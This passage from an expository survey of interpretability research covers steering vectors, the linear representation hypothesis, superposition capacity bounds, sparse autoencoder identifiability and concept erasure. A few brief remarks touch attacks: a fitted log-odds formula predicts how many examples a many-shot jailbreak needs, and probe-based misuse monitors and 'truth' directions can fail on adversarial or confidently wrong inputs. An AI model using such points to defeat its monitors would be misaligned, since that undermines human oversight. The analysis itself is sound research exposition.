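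This is a strong objection to treating perpendicularity as evidence that training organised the concepts by meaning. But it doesn't affect the theorem. It also doesn't affect the finding that word pairs share a direction, because Park and colleagues compared those pairs with random pairs. Perpendicularity is useful for steering whatever its cause, since adding a vector nearly perpendicular to unrelated concepts barely changes them. Golechha and colleagues also argue that steering in both directions is impossible when opposite concepts are perpendicular, but whether it is possible depends on the vector added. If joy and sadness are perpendicular unit vectors j and s, adding j leaves sadness unchanged, while adding j − s raises joy by 1 and lowers sadness by 1.

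### Concepts without word pairs

In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) show that word pairs cannot capture truthfulness. For example, "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single word in it makes it so. Pairs can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Lee and colleagues add that the pair-based definition does not naturally cover features that researchers have found with sparse autoencoders, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

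Nguyen and Leng start from pairs of prompts, such as truthful and untruthful ones, and record the activation differences d₁, …, d_k. They assume that the directions of these differences scatter evenly around the concept's true direction. In the simplest version of their method, the most likely true direction is then that of

d₁/‖d₁‖ + … + d_k/‖d_k‖.

Dividing each difference by its length gives every pair equal weight. For the differences (1, 0) and (0, 10), the formula points along (1, 1), while a plain average points almost entirely along the second difference.

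Nguyen and Leng's method works at any layer and for any concept with contrasting prompts, because it doesn't require word pairs or separability. Park and colleagues needed both to prove that steering doesn't change other concepts. Without them, Nguyen and Leng's method only guarantees a good estimate of the average direction.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) prove a similar guarantee. They prove that their method, dual steering, which starts from a linear probe, changes the target concept while changing others as little as possible. Like the earlier theorem, this one covers only representations that directly determine the output probabilities through softmax.

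### Steering as a shift in log-odds

In a middle layer, a small steering vector v changes the final activation by roughly J(x)v, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the steered one. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" then change by about

(J(x)v)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

At the last layer, J(x) is the identity matrix, so adding a vector changes the log-odds by the same amount for every text. At earlier layers, J(x) depends on the text, so the same vector could add 2 to the log-odds for one text and subtract 1 for another.

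Averages over many prompts can still be very regular. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, some typical of personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They put up to 128 examples of answers in character into the prompt, and also steered the model towards the persona with varying strength. Their account treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief that it should play the persona, and the examples as evidence. In outline, the log-odds of an answer in character are

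b + a·m + k·N^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the researchers fit the other constants to the data. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

The formula explains why steering can seem to have no effect and then suddenly control the model's behaviour. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.20 to 0.65, but raises 0.01 only to 0.07. The formula also predicts how many examples an attacker using many-shot jailbreaking would need to push the model past the turning point. However, Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours on which they expected both methods to work well, so their result shows that log-odds are a good scale for measuring steering in those cases, but not that every vector produces a constant shift.

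### Vectors that push the wrong way

Results on individual prompts are much less regular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* summarises a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat with average activation differences. On a significant share of inputs, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect, partly because the models were biased towards particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that the dataset is largely responsible.

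*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for constructing steering vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely and was often reversed. These reversals are compatible with the smooth curves of Bigelow and colleagues, since shifts of +2, +2 and −1 still average +1. Steering worked better when the activation differences in the training set pointed in similar directions, that is, when the subspace form of the hypothesis was closer to being true.

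Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, turn this into a check that a researcher can run before steering. Let μ be the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. They divide its squared length by the spread within the two groups:

‖μ‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it).

Across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how quickly the behaviour changed as steering strength increased, or 0.74 after controlling for the dataset. In a simulation with a known feature direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close μ was to that direction. Weak separation may therefore mean that the vector has missed the feature. But a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained. Bhattarai and Alhanai also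 did not test whether steering damages free-form writing.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering only requires places in the network where adding a vector has a predictable effect, even if the linear representation hypothesis doesn't hold for every concept, layer or model. They regard steering as a way of adapting a model, like fine-tuning. They judge that vectors made from activation differences are usually reliable in standard settings, but that the evidence on whether they generalise is mixed. This position is reasonable for an engineer who can test the vector on the prompts that matter, but it gives less support to a researcher who wants to infer from successful steering that the vector is the model's own representation of the concept.

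### Many vectors with one effect

That inference requires the steering vector to be identifiable, meaning that the evidence determines its direction uniquely. The effect on the target concept is not enough to do this. In the four-word example, every vector of the form (2, t) adds 2 to the log-odds of "queen" over "king". To find the right one, we also have to look at the log-odds of French, which change by 2 + t and so stay the same only when t = −2. Likewise, the direction in Park and colleagues' theorem is unique because it must leave thousands of other concepts unchanged.

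Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even the model's full output cannot identify a steering vector v in a middle layer. For small steering strengths, they approximate the change in the model's word scores by a matrix of derivatives times v. If this matrix sends some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives the same approximate change.

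The algebra is correct, but it needs one v₀ that the matrix sends to zero for every prompt, even though the matrix changes with the prompt. Such a vector may not exist. The activation has a few thousand entries and the output has a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary, so every direction might affect some score slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large networks respond very weakly to many directions. That evidence supports the claim that many vectors are almost equivalent, which is already a problem in practice.

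They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random unit vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But this is a weak test, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector barely overlaps with any particular direction. They also compared each steering vector with one from a different method, which uses the direction along which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in opposing directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Perhaps both vectors steer equally well, but the scores could also be similar because neither vector did much. Comparing the vectors only with each other cannot distinguish between these explanations.

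It may be easier to establish whether a model represents a concept linearly than to identify which vector represents it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a 2024 theorem about models that agree on the probability of every output. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all of these models or in none. Identifying the vector matters more when someone wants to use it on new data. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) argues that a direction the evidence doesn't identify may steer well on familiar data but fail when the data change.

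### Straight lines between curved points

Adding more and more of a steering vector moves the activation along a straight line. The theorem covers the odds of separable concepts along that line, but doesn't guarantee that the activations on it resemble any that the model normally produces. For example, the days of the week lie around a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of its centre, where the activation is only slightly nearer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to the other days.

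Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". For each set they fitted a curve through the average activation for each answer, and a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves matched closely, while straight-line distances between activations were a poorer match:

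| Task | Correlation with output distance: along the curve | Correlation with output distance: straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then moved activations from one answer to another in small steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

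The straight and curved paths end at the same activation, so the choice between them affects only the intermediate steps. Those steps matter in ordinary steering because researchers set the strength by trial and may stop anywhere along the line. Following the curve also requires a list of the concept's values and enough examples to fit the curve, which is feasible for weekdays but much harder for honesty. It may also be wrong to call the space between two days natural, since Gupta and colleagues found no ordinary sentences whose activations fall there.

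### Confidence in place of correctness

A direction can also be reliable for both reading and steering a concept other than the one it is labelled with. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions labelled "correct", "safe" or "unbiased" often track how much probability the model gives an answer. They define an answer's basin mass as the total probability of all the continuations that lead to it. Since models usually give correct answers more probability than wrong ones, a probe for correctness and a probe for basin mass will normally agree.

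To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained probes on accurately labeled pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In one condition the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer, and in the other to the wrong one. On the same held-out questions, probes from the first condition picked correct answers better than a simple baseline that uses the model's own average log-probability, and probes from the second did worse than the baseline. The team also trained probes only on wrong answers, to tell the more probable from the less probable. These probes still beat the baseline at picking correct answers on two of three datasets.

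Steering followed the same pattern. On questions about social bias and safety, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B strengthened whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong.

This rule differs from the constant shift of Park and colleagues. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.20 against one alternative. Adding 2 to its log-odds raises the probability to 0.65. If steering instead exaggerates the existing preference, for example by doubling the log-odds, the probability falls to 0.06. Both rules raise the probability when the correct answer starts above one half, so an evaluation that uses mostly questions the model already gets right could easily miss the difference.

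The second rule doesn't describe all steering. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, answers in character started out unlikely, and steering still raised their odds. Yu and colleagues limit their claim to broad judgements about answers, such as correctness and safety, and they tested four models from two families. Within those limits, their result is a warning for anyone who uses a "truth" direction to catch a model's mistakes, because the direction is most likely to be wrong when the model is confidently mistaken.

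## Recovering many features from few dimensions

The probes and steering vectors discussed so far each started from a concept the researcher chose, such as French or gender. A sparse autoencoder has to find the feature directions from the activations alone, and there may be far more directions than the activation has dimensions. Whether this can work depends on how many features a layer can hold in readable form and whether the activations determine the directions.

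### Superposition

An activation with 4,096 entries can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular feature directions, and a language model presumably represents many more properties of text than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models do this through superposition, storing features along overlapping directions so that there can be more features than dimensions. This can work if the features are sparse, meaning only a few are present in any one text.

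Three features in a plane show how. Let their vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0),  a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's vector. If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero gives the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the threshold still works. But if all three are present, their vectors sum to zero, so the activation is the same as when none are present. Two dimensions are therefore enough to read these three features this way as long as all three are never present at once.

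Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a small demonstration that real activations add up in this way. They passed three photographs through an image network, one of a dog, one of a cat and one of both animals. The sum of the activations for the dog and the cat was close to the activation for the photograph of both. Across ten such examples, the summed activations matched clearly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), but summed pixels did not (p ≈ 0.88). The experiment doesn't show how many features fit into one layer, but there is a theory that addresses this question.

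### Storing a feature and reading it

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that people often treat as one. Let z be the list of strengths of m features, each between −1 and 1, with at most k of them non-zero. Linear representation is the familiar sum, written with a matrix A whose columns are the representation vectors:

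h = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

Linear accessibility says that every feature i also has a probe vector bᵢ that reads it to within a tolerance ε, for every such z:

|bᵢ·h − zᵢ| < ε.

The toy version of the onion-like code in recurrent networks satisfies the first claim but not the second.

Substituting the sum into the probe shows what can go wrong:

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

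The second part is interference. The reading is accurate if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and the interference is small, and neither condition requires aᵢ and aⱼ to be perpendicular.

Suppose French has the representation vector (1, 0) and formality has (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. If we use the representation vectors themselves as probes, a formal English text gets a French reading of 0.6. The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) avoid this:

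(1, −0.75)·(1, 0) = 1,  (1, −0.75)·(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0,

(0, 1.25)·(1, 0) = 0,  (0, 1.25)·(0.6, 0.8) = 1.

Each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector, so it reads its own feature exactly. The two probes aren't perpendicular to each other either (their cosine is −0.6). Both have length 1.25, so random noise in the activation is 25% larger in their readings than it would be with probes of length 1.

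The paper pushes this to an extreme. Take unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a* and b* that are all nearly perpendicular, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a*,  bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*.

Any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its representation vector. The probes still work, because bᵢ·aⱼ is about 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise. So a low cosine between a probe and a steering vector doesn't prove that they concern different features. This can't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, because each probe must then nearly coincide with its own representation vector, and vectors for different features must be nearly perpendicular.

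A sparse autoencoder's encoder weights act as probes, and its decoder directions act as representation vectors. Under linear representation, each feature has one of each, and the two can differ. There need not be a single set of "true" directions, though researchers have wondered whether the encoder or the decoder contains them.

A linear decoder cannot read three features exactly from two dimensions. The nine products bᵢ·aⱼ would have to form the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3, but a matrix of dot products of two-dimensional vectors has rank at most 2. When there are more features than dimensions, either the readings must be approximate or the decoder must be non-linear.

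### The price of linear decoding

A layer needs only about k·log(m/k) dimensions for a non-linear decoder to recover m features with k active at once. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder, called basis pursuit, picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the activation.

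For linear probes, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that about k²·log m dimensions are enough, and that at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. With a million features and natural logarithms, the two sufficient amounts are:

| Decoder | Formula | k = 10 | k = 100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | k·log(m/k) | 115 | 921 | 8 times |
| Linear | k²·log m | 1,382 | 138,155 | 100 times |

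These figures omit constant factors, so they show only how the number of dimensions needed grows. The constants can be large. The construction behind the linear bound needs roughly 4k²·log(m)/ε² dimensions. For k = 10 and ε = ½, that is about 22,000, more than five times the size of an activation in LLaMA-2 7B.

In both formulas, m appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when a linear probe must be able to read every feature. Superposition is therefore compatible with the strict version of the hypothesis, though linear decoding limits how many features can be active at once.

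The proof that k²·log m dimensions are enough uses random vectors. The entries of A are random signs, scaled so that each column has length 1, and the same columns serve as probes. The chance that any given pair of columns overlaps by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2), where d is the number of dimensions. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so once d exceeds about 4·log(m)/μ², some choice of signs has no overlap above μ. At most k features interfere with any reading, so the total error stays below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε and makes the required d about 4k²·log(m)/ε².

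The lower bound must hold for every design, including those whose probes differ from the representation vectors. The proof uses the m × m matrix of products bᵢ·aⱼ, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a matrix must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. If d is too small, applying this theorem to every group of about m/(4k) features shows that each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to pick up interference from 2k other features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, so an input with exactly those k features makes the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

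The argument also covers yes-or-no features read with a threshold, so adding a constant and a non-linear step to each probe doesn't significantly raise the capacity. The argument requires an error ε > √5·k^(3/2)/√m. With a million features, ε must be above 0.07 for k = 10 and above 2.2 for k = 100. Feature strengths lie between −1 and 1, so the bound is useless for k = 100.

An input that combines the k worst features may never occur in practice. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 features active at full strength, the typical error is about 0.16, because two random directions have a cosine of about ±1/64 and interference of mixed sign mostly cancels. But if someone picks the 100 features that interfere most with one probe, all with the same sign, the error is about 6. The k² bound protects against this second case. A researcher who studies ordinary text may not need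 that protection, but someone who monitors a model for misuse might, because an attacker can choose the text.

### Known directions

Basis pursuit requires the decoder to know A. Given A, there is a simple condition under which only one sparse list of strengths fits each activation. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between two representation vectors of length 1. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that a list with k active features is the only one that short if

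k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, so the activation determines the strengths whenever at most five features are active.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that two different lists, each with at most k active features, give the same activation. Their difference v has at most 2k non-zero entries, and Av = 0. Let vᵢ be the entry of v with the largest absolute value. Taking the dot product of Av with aᵢ gives

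0 = vᵢ + the sum of vⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ) over the other entries, so |vᵢ| ≤ (2k − 1)·μ·|vᵢ|.

A second list can exist only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1. With μ = 0.1 and k = 5, that value is 0.9, so no second list exists.

The three vectors in the plane have μ = 0.5, which guarantees uniqueness only when one feature is active. With two active features, uniqueness does fail if strengths can be negative, because a₁ + a₂ = −a₃.

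The condition is stricter than necessary because it considers only pairs of directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead require that no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out. For some positive γ, every v with at most 2k non-zero entries must satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. Uniqueness follows because Av = 0 then implies v = 0 for every such v.

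A unique list can still be slow to find. Klindt and colleagues note that the search is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Instead of searching, a standard sparse autoencoder uses an encoder that computes each strength with one probe, a constant and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each strength is therefore a linear reading with a threshold, so the encoder is subject to the limits of linear decoding rather than covered by the more generous guarantee for basis pursuit. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such encoders cannot achieve optimal recovery, and experiments in which more flexible encoders recovered the strengths better.

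### Unknown directions

In a language model, nobody knows A either. Without further assumptions nobody can recover it, because for any invertible matrix M

Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z),

so the directions AM with strengths M⁻¹z fit every activation equally well. Sparsity can break the tie, since M⁻¹ usually turns a short list of strengths into a long one. A dictionary, which here means the full set of directions, is identifiable if the only equally sparse alternatives reorder or rescale it.

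Klindt and colleagues argue in three steps that researchers can recover interpretable features from trained networks. First, Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a classifier reaches the lowest possible training loss, its activations are a linear function of the variables that generated the data. Second, researchers apply sparse coding to those activations to separate the variables. Third, they check the result by how interpretable the features are, assuming that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture.

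Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the steps are not yet compatible. The theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, which excludes the case sparse coding is supposed to handle, where features outnumber dimensions. It also assumes dense variables on a sphere, while sparse coding requires sparse ones.

Peng and colleagues assume linear representation rather than derive it. Their uniqueness theorem assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most k of the m directions, and that no 2k of these directions are close to linearly dependent. Every combination of k features must also occur, with strengths varied enough that the activations don't all fall into a few lower-dimensional slices. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly with m directions and at most k active features is the same dictionary in a different order. Any exact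 dictionary needs at least k active features for some input, and one with fewer than m directions needs at least 2k.

They explain the idea with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save words by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would have to add a term for "no sidewalk", and would then use as many terms as it takes to describe the pair as "tree" and "sidewalk". Separate words are the better choice as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart.

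The assumption that every combination occurs is very strong. There are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features from a million, and many of these combinations make no sense, such as one that includes both "this sentence is entirely in French" and "this sentence is entirely in Russian".

Uniqueness also fails if one feature implies another. Let z₁ be the strength of "is about music" and z₂ that of "is about jazz", so that z₂ is positive only when z₁ is. For any λ ≥ 0,

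z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

Both sides use two active features for a text about jazz and one for a text about other music. Sparsity therefore can't determine whether the jazz direction is a₂ or a₂ − λa₁. Both versions identify the same texts as being about jazz, so the ambiguity doesn't affect detecting the topic. But the amount of "music" added by steering with the jazz direction depends on λ.

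Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove a different kind of identifiability: under suitable conditions, models with identical output probabilities share many linear properties. They also characterise which models have identical probabilities, without a diversity assumption that earlier results needed. One such linear property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". In the simplest case, where the activations of the two models differ by an invertible matrix M, the reason is short. If

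h(easiest) − h(easy) = c·(h(luckiest) − h(lucky)),

multiplying both sides by M gives the same equation for the other model, with the same c.

The theorem means that a linear property of this kind doesn't depend on how a particular model implements its outputs. But it doesn't determine a unique dictionary, and two models trained separately never have exactly the same outputs. A change of coordinates also alters the cosines between directions, so Donoho and Elad's condition can hold in one model and fail in another that differs only by that change, even though sparse lists are unique in both or in neither.

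### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If the activations determine the dictionary and training finds it, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should agree except for the order of their entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

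For one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries trained from different seeds shared 42% of their entries. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries per dictionary, the share was 30%. Even among nine dictionaries trained from different seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

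Some of the unshared entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of this entry scored 0.865 out of 1 on new text. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to something else. One training run can therefore miss interpretable features that another finds.

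Autoencoders with larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, and those trained for longer agreed more. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each activation, agreed less than an older design that uses ReLU and penalises large feature strengths.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) proves that two training runs will approach the same directions if they have the same training objective and enough data to estimate it, training approaches the optimum, and the optimum determines the directions. Paulo and Belrose used the same objective and the same data in the same order, so the disagreement between their seeds must come from a failure of one of the last two conditions. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to optimisation, because the training loss has many local optima where a run can get stuck.

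There is also evidence that the optimum does not always determine every direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general directions and 20 confined to a shared plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but not the 20. The uniqueness condition predicts this failure because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition on groups of 2k directions fails as soon as two features can be active together.

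According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of the same line of work, the entries that vary with the seed in real models carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. The subspace is therefore reproducible for these entries, but a claim about a single direction within it applies only to one run.

The directions an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched entries was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, so it is a poor indicator of whether the directions have stabilized. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds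 alongside reconstruction error. They add that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones tend not to be.

### Tests with planted features

Two runs can agree and both be wrong, but with artificial activations the researcher knows the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. Earlier tests had typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes the features much easier to recover.

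When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three autoencoders recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 for one of them), although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Since TopK succeeded, the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three failed because of their objectives or their training. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that these three allowed other solutions because they limit the number of active entries less strictly.

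With more realistic frequencies, where the most common features occurred up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. All four explained 71% of the variance. Because a rare feature adds very little to the average reconstruction error, the directions they found belonged almost entirely to the most frequent features, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

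A method must also read the features' strengths after finding their directions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the formula for non-linear decoding gives about 100 dimensions, and the formula for linear decoding gives about 3,200. These figures again leave out the constants, but an encoder with one linear probe per feature isn't guaranteed to read the strengths correctly in 100 dimensions, even if its decoder has found every direction.

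Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, to compare fully trained autoencoders with three partly random baselines. The first kept its decoder directions at their random initial values. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third kept its encoder weights random. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. The gap was larger for explained variance, at 0.79 for the baselines and 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoders.

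The second baseline is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves room for substantial learning. But if such restrictions barely lower a score, a high score doesn't prove that the directions are right. This weakens the last step of the argument by Klindt and colleagues, which uses interpretability to show that sparse coding has found the true features.

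### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then explained 100 entries from each autoencoder. They scored each explanation by whether it helped a language model tell which words in a text the entry responded to.

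Random and trained networks scored similarly in many settings, especially in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. In the smallest models, trained networks scored noticeably higher. As a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each input word with fresh random numbers. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the method needs some structure in the input.

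The sum of directions itself suggests an explanation. Suppose the word vectors that enter the network are already sparse sums, x = Dz. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which is a sparse sum of the same features along new directions. In toy experiments, small random networks with non-linear steps also preserved this structure, and some results suggest that they can strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in language models.

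On this account, an autoencoder that finds a direction for the word "serendipitous" in a random network describes the activations correctly. The assumptions behind the recovery theorems can all still hold, because the theorems concern the activations and don't depend on how the network got its weights. But we can't infer that an interpretable entry represents something the network learned in training.

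Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words, and this measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while most entries in random networks kept responding to one word or a few. They also point to a study of chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork may not be a sparse property of the input in the way that a rare word is, so a random network would have less sparse structure to pass along from its input. They claim only that average interpretability scores can't show that autoencoders find anything learned in language models, not that autoencoders find nothing learned.

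### Features that recur across sizes

Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic reading of the unstable dictionaries. An autoencoder with too few entries for all the features should recover the common ones first. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(n) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the n most common. Their theorem says that a dictionary with n entries approximately recovers feature i if

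pᵢ ≥ C·T(n),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The theorem assumes that no feature always comes with another, that the limit on active entries is right, and that the reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers few features, on the order of √n for a dictionary with n entries. For 131,072 entries, that is about 362, ignoring constants. The recovered fraction was much larger in simulations. The theorem is mainly useful for predicting that small dictionaries will share entries with all larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both.

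To test this, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. In the same comparison, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave a median of 1% shared directions and never more than 15%.

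As a dictionary grows, narrower entries for particular beginnings tend to replace the entry for a general feature such as "starts with the letter a". The theory's third prediction is that the general entry will return in a large enough dictionary, and in some cases it did. But this temporary loss disappeared when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use more active entries per text, so the limit on active entries had probably caused much of the apparent splitting into narrower entries.

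These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The 30% figure for Llama, by contrast, covers a whole dictionary of about 131,000 entries and also requires the encoder vectors to match. Both findings are consistent with a stable core of common features and an unstable long tail of rarer ones.

The theorem predicts that some directions will recur, but not how many, because C is unknown. The 70% result is therefore encouraging but doesn't precisely confirm the theorem. The comparison with principal components shows that stability isn't automatic with this kind of data. It doesn't show whether the recurring features come from the model's training or from the text, whose structure also carried through Heap and colleagues' random networks. Repeating the test on an embedding model with random weights would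 help separate these explanations.

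## Removing a concept so that no linear classifier can find it

The recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders require strong assumptions about how features combine in an activation. A theorem about concept erasure requires none of these assumptions, and it holds equally for a trained network, an untrained network or a table of blood pressure readings. However, its conclusion is narrower than people often suppose.

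### Equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) works out when an activation h does not help a linear probe predict a label z, such as French or English. The probe computes a score b + w·h, and a loss ℓ measures how badly the score fits the label. The result covers any non-negative loss that is convex in the score, meaning that the loss at an average of several scores never exceeds the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error both meet these conditions.

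Activations linearly guard z if, for every such loss, no linear predictor does better on average than the best constant. The theorem states that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean activation:

E[h | French] = E[h | English] = μ.

One direction of the proof takes a single line. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, so

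E[ℓ(b + w·h, z)] ≥ E[ℓ(b + w·E[h | z], z)] = E[ℓ(b + w·μ, z)].

The right-hand side is the loss of the constant score b + w·μ, so for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

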